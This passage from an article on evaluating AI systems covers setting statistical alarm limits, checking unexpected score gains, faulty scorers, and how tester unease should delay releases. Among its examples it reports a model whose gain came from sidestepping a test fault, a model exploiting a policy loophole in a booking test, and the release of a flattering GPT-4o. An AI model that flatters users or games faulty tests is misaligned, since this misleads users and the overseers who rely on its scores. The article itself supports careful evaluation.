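Other companies describe a process without saying what result would trigger it. AWS recommends minimum scores for each category but suggests no values. After its problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised broader tests, gradual rollouts and waiting periods for risky changes, but gave no score at which it would reverse one. Its data team initially required an agent to reach about 90% accuracy in each subject area before launching it there, but Anthropic names no level at which it would withdraw the agent.

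A published number would be of limited use to another team, because normal variation depends on how many answers a team scores. A three-point drop is two standard errors for a team that scores 400 answers a day, but well within normal variation for one that scores 40, where the standard error is 4.7 points. Teams can instead copy the method for setting the limit. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general approach, which is to choose an alarm limit that controls false alarms while nothing is wrong and keeps the delay in detecting a real problem as short as possible. It also suggests monitoring human corrections and the error rates of particular groups.

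### Unexpected gains

A team should investigate a surprising improvement as carefully as a drop. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, based on a talk by Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra, describes a newer model that beat its predecessor by nine points on a data analysis test. Before reporting the gain to Anthropic's researchers, Buleandra read the records of the model's work. The newer model tended to add a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows a database returns, and this happened to avoid a fault in the test software. Much of the improvement disappeared after he repaired the fault.

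More runs would not have exposed this, because the newer model consistently avoided the fault. The reading is manageable if the team focuses on tasks whose result changed. On a test of 200 tasks, a nine-point gain might consist of 24 new passes and six new failures. Reading those 30 records takes five hours at ten minutes each.

Faulty tests can reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic describes METR tasks that asked agents to reach a certain score, while the scoring code required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. Faulty tests can also hide improvements. On a flight-booking test, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but the scorer marked it as a failure.

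If its pass rate jumps from 90% to 94%, the shop should rerun the scorer on the old labelled set, check whether customers are asking easier questions and have reviewers score a fresh sample. It should not raise the baseline until it knows the cause. If a fault in the scorer caused the rise, fixing that fault later would look like a drop in quality against the higher baseline.

### When reviewers are uneasy but the scores are good

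OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease, and only later promised to let testers' impressions block a release. The safety tests that could block a release at the time mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for false statements and deception more to track progress.

The newsletter Interconnects reasonably objects that models often seem odd during development, that it is hard to work out what is wrong with them, and that relying on impressions feels risky. Testers may also dislike a change simply because it is unfamiliar.

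Arithmetic supports the argument against an absolute veto. Suppose a team has five testers, and each independently objects to 10% of good releases and 50% of bad ones. If one objection is enough to block a release, the team stops 97% of the bad releases but also 41% of the good ones. If it takes two objections, the team stops 81% of the bad releases and only 8% of the good ones. This calculation assumes independent judgments, but real testers talk to one another, so the team should collect their verdicts separately.

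Testers' unease should therefore delay a release rather than cancel it. One objection could trigger a day of checks, and two could hold the release until the team has investigated. The testers pick out the answers that bother them and try to describe the fault. Other reviewers then compare answers from the old and new versions on that point, without knowing which is which. If a tester at the shop thinks the assistant has become too eager to please, the team might ask reviewers which answer agrees with the customer more than the policy allows.

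If the reviewers confirm the fault, the team has a new criterion and a reason to hold the release. If they find nothing, a named person should decide whether to go ahead and record why. Going ahead is usually reasonable for a small wording change that the shop can reverse in minutes. An expert's unexplained doubt justifies a longer delay when the release is a new model that gives medical advice.
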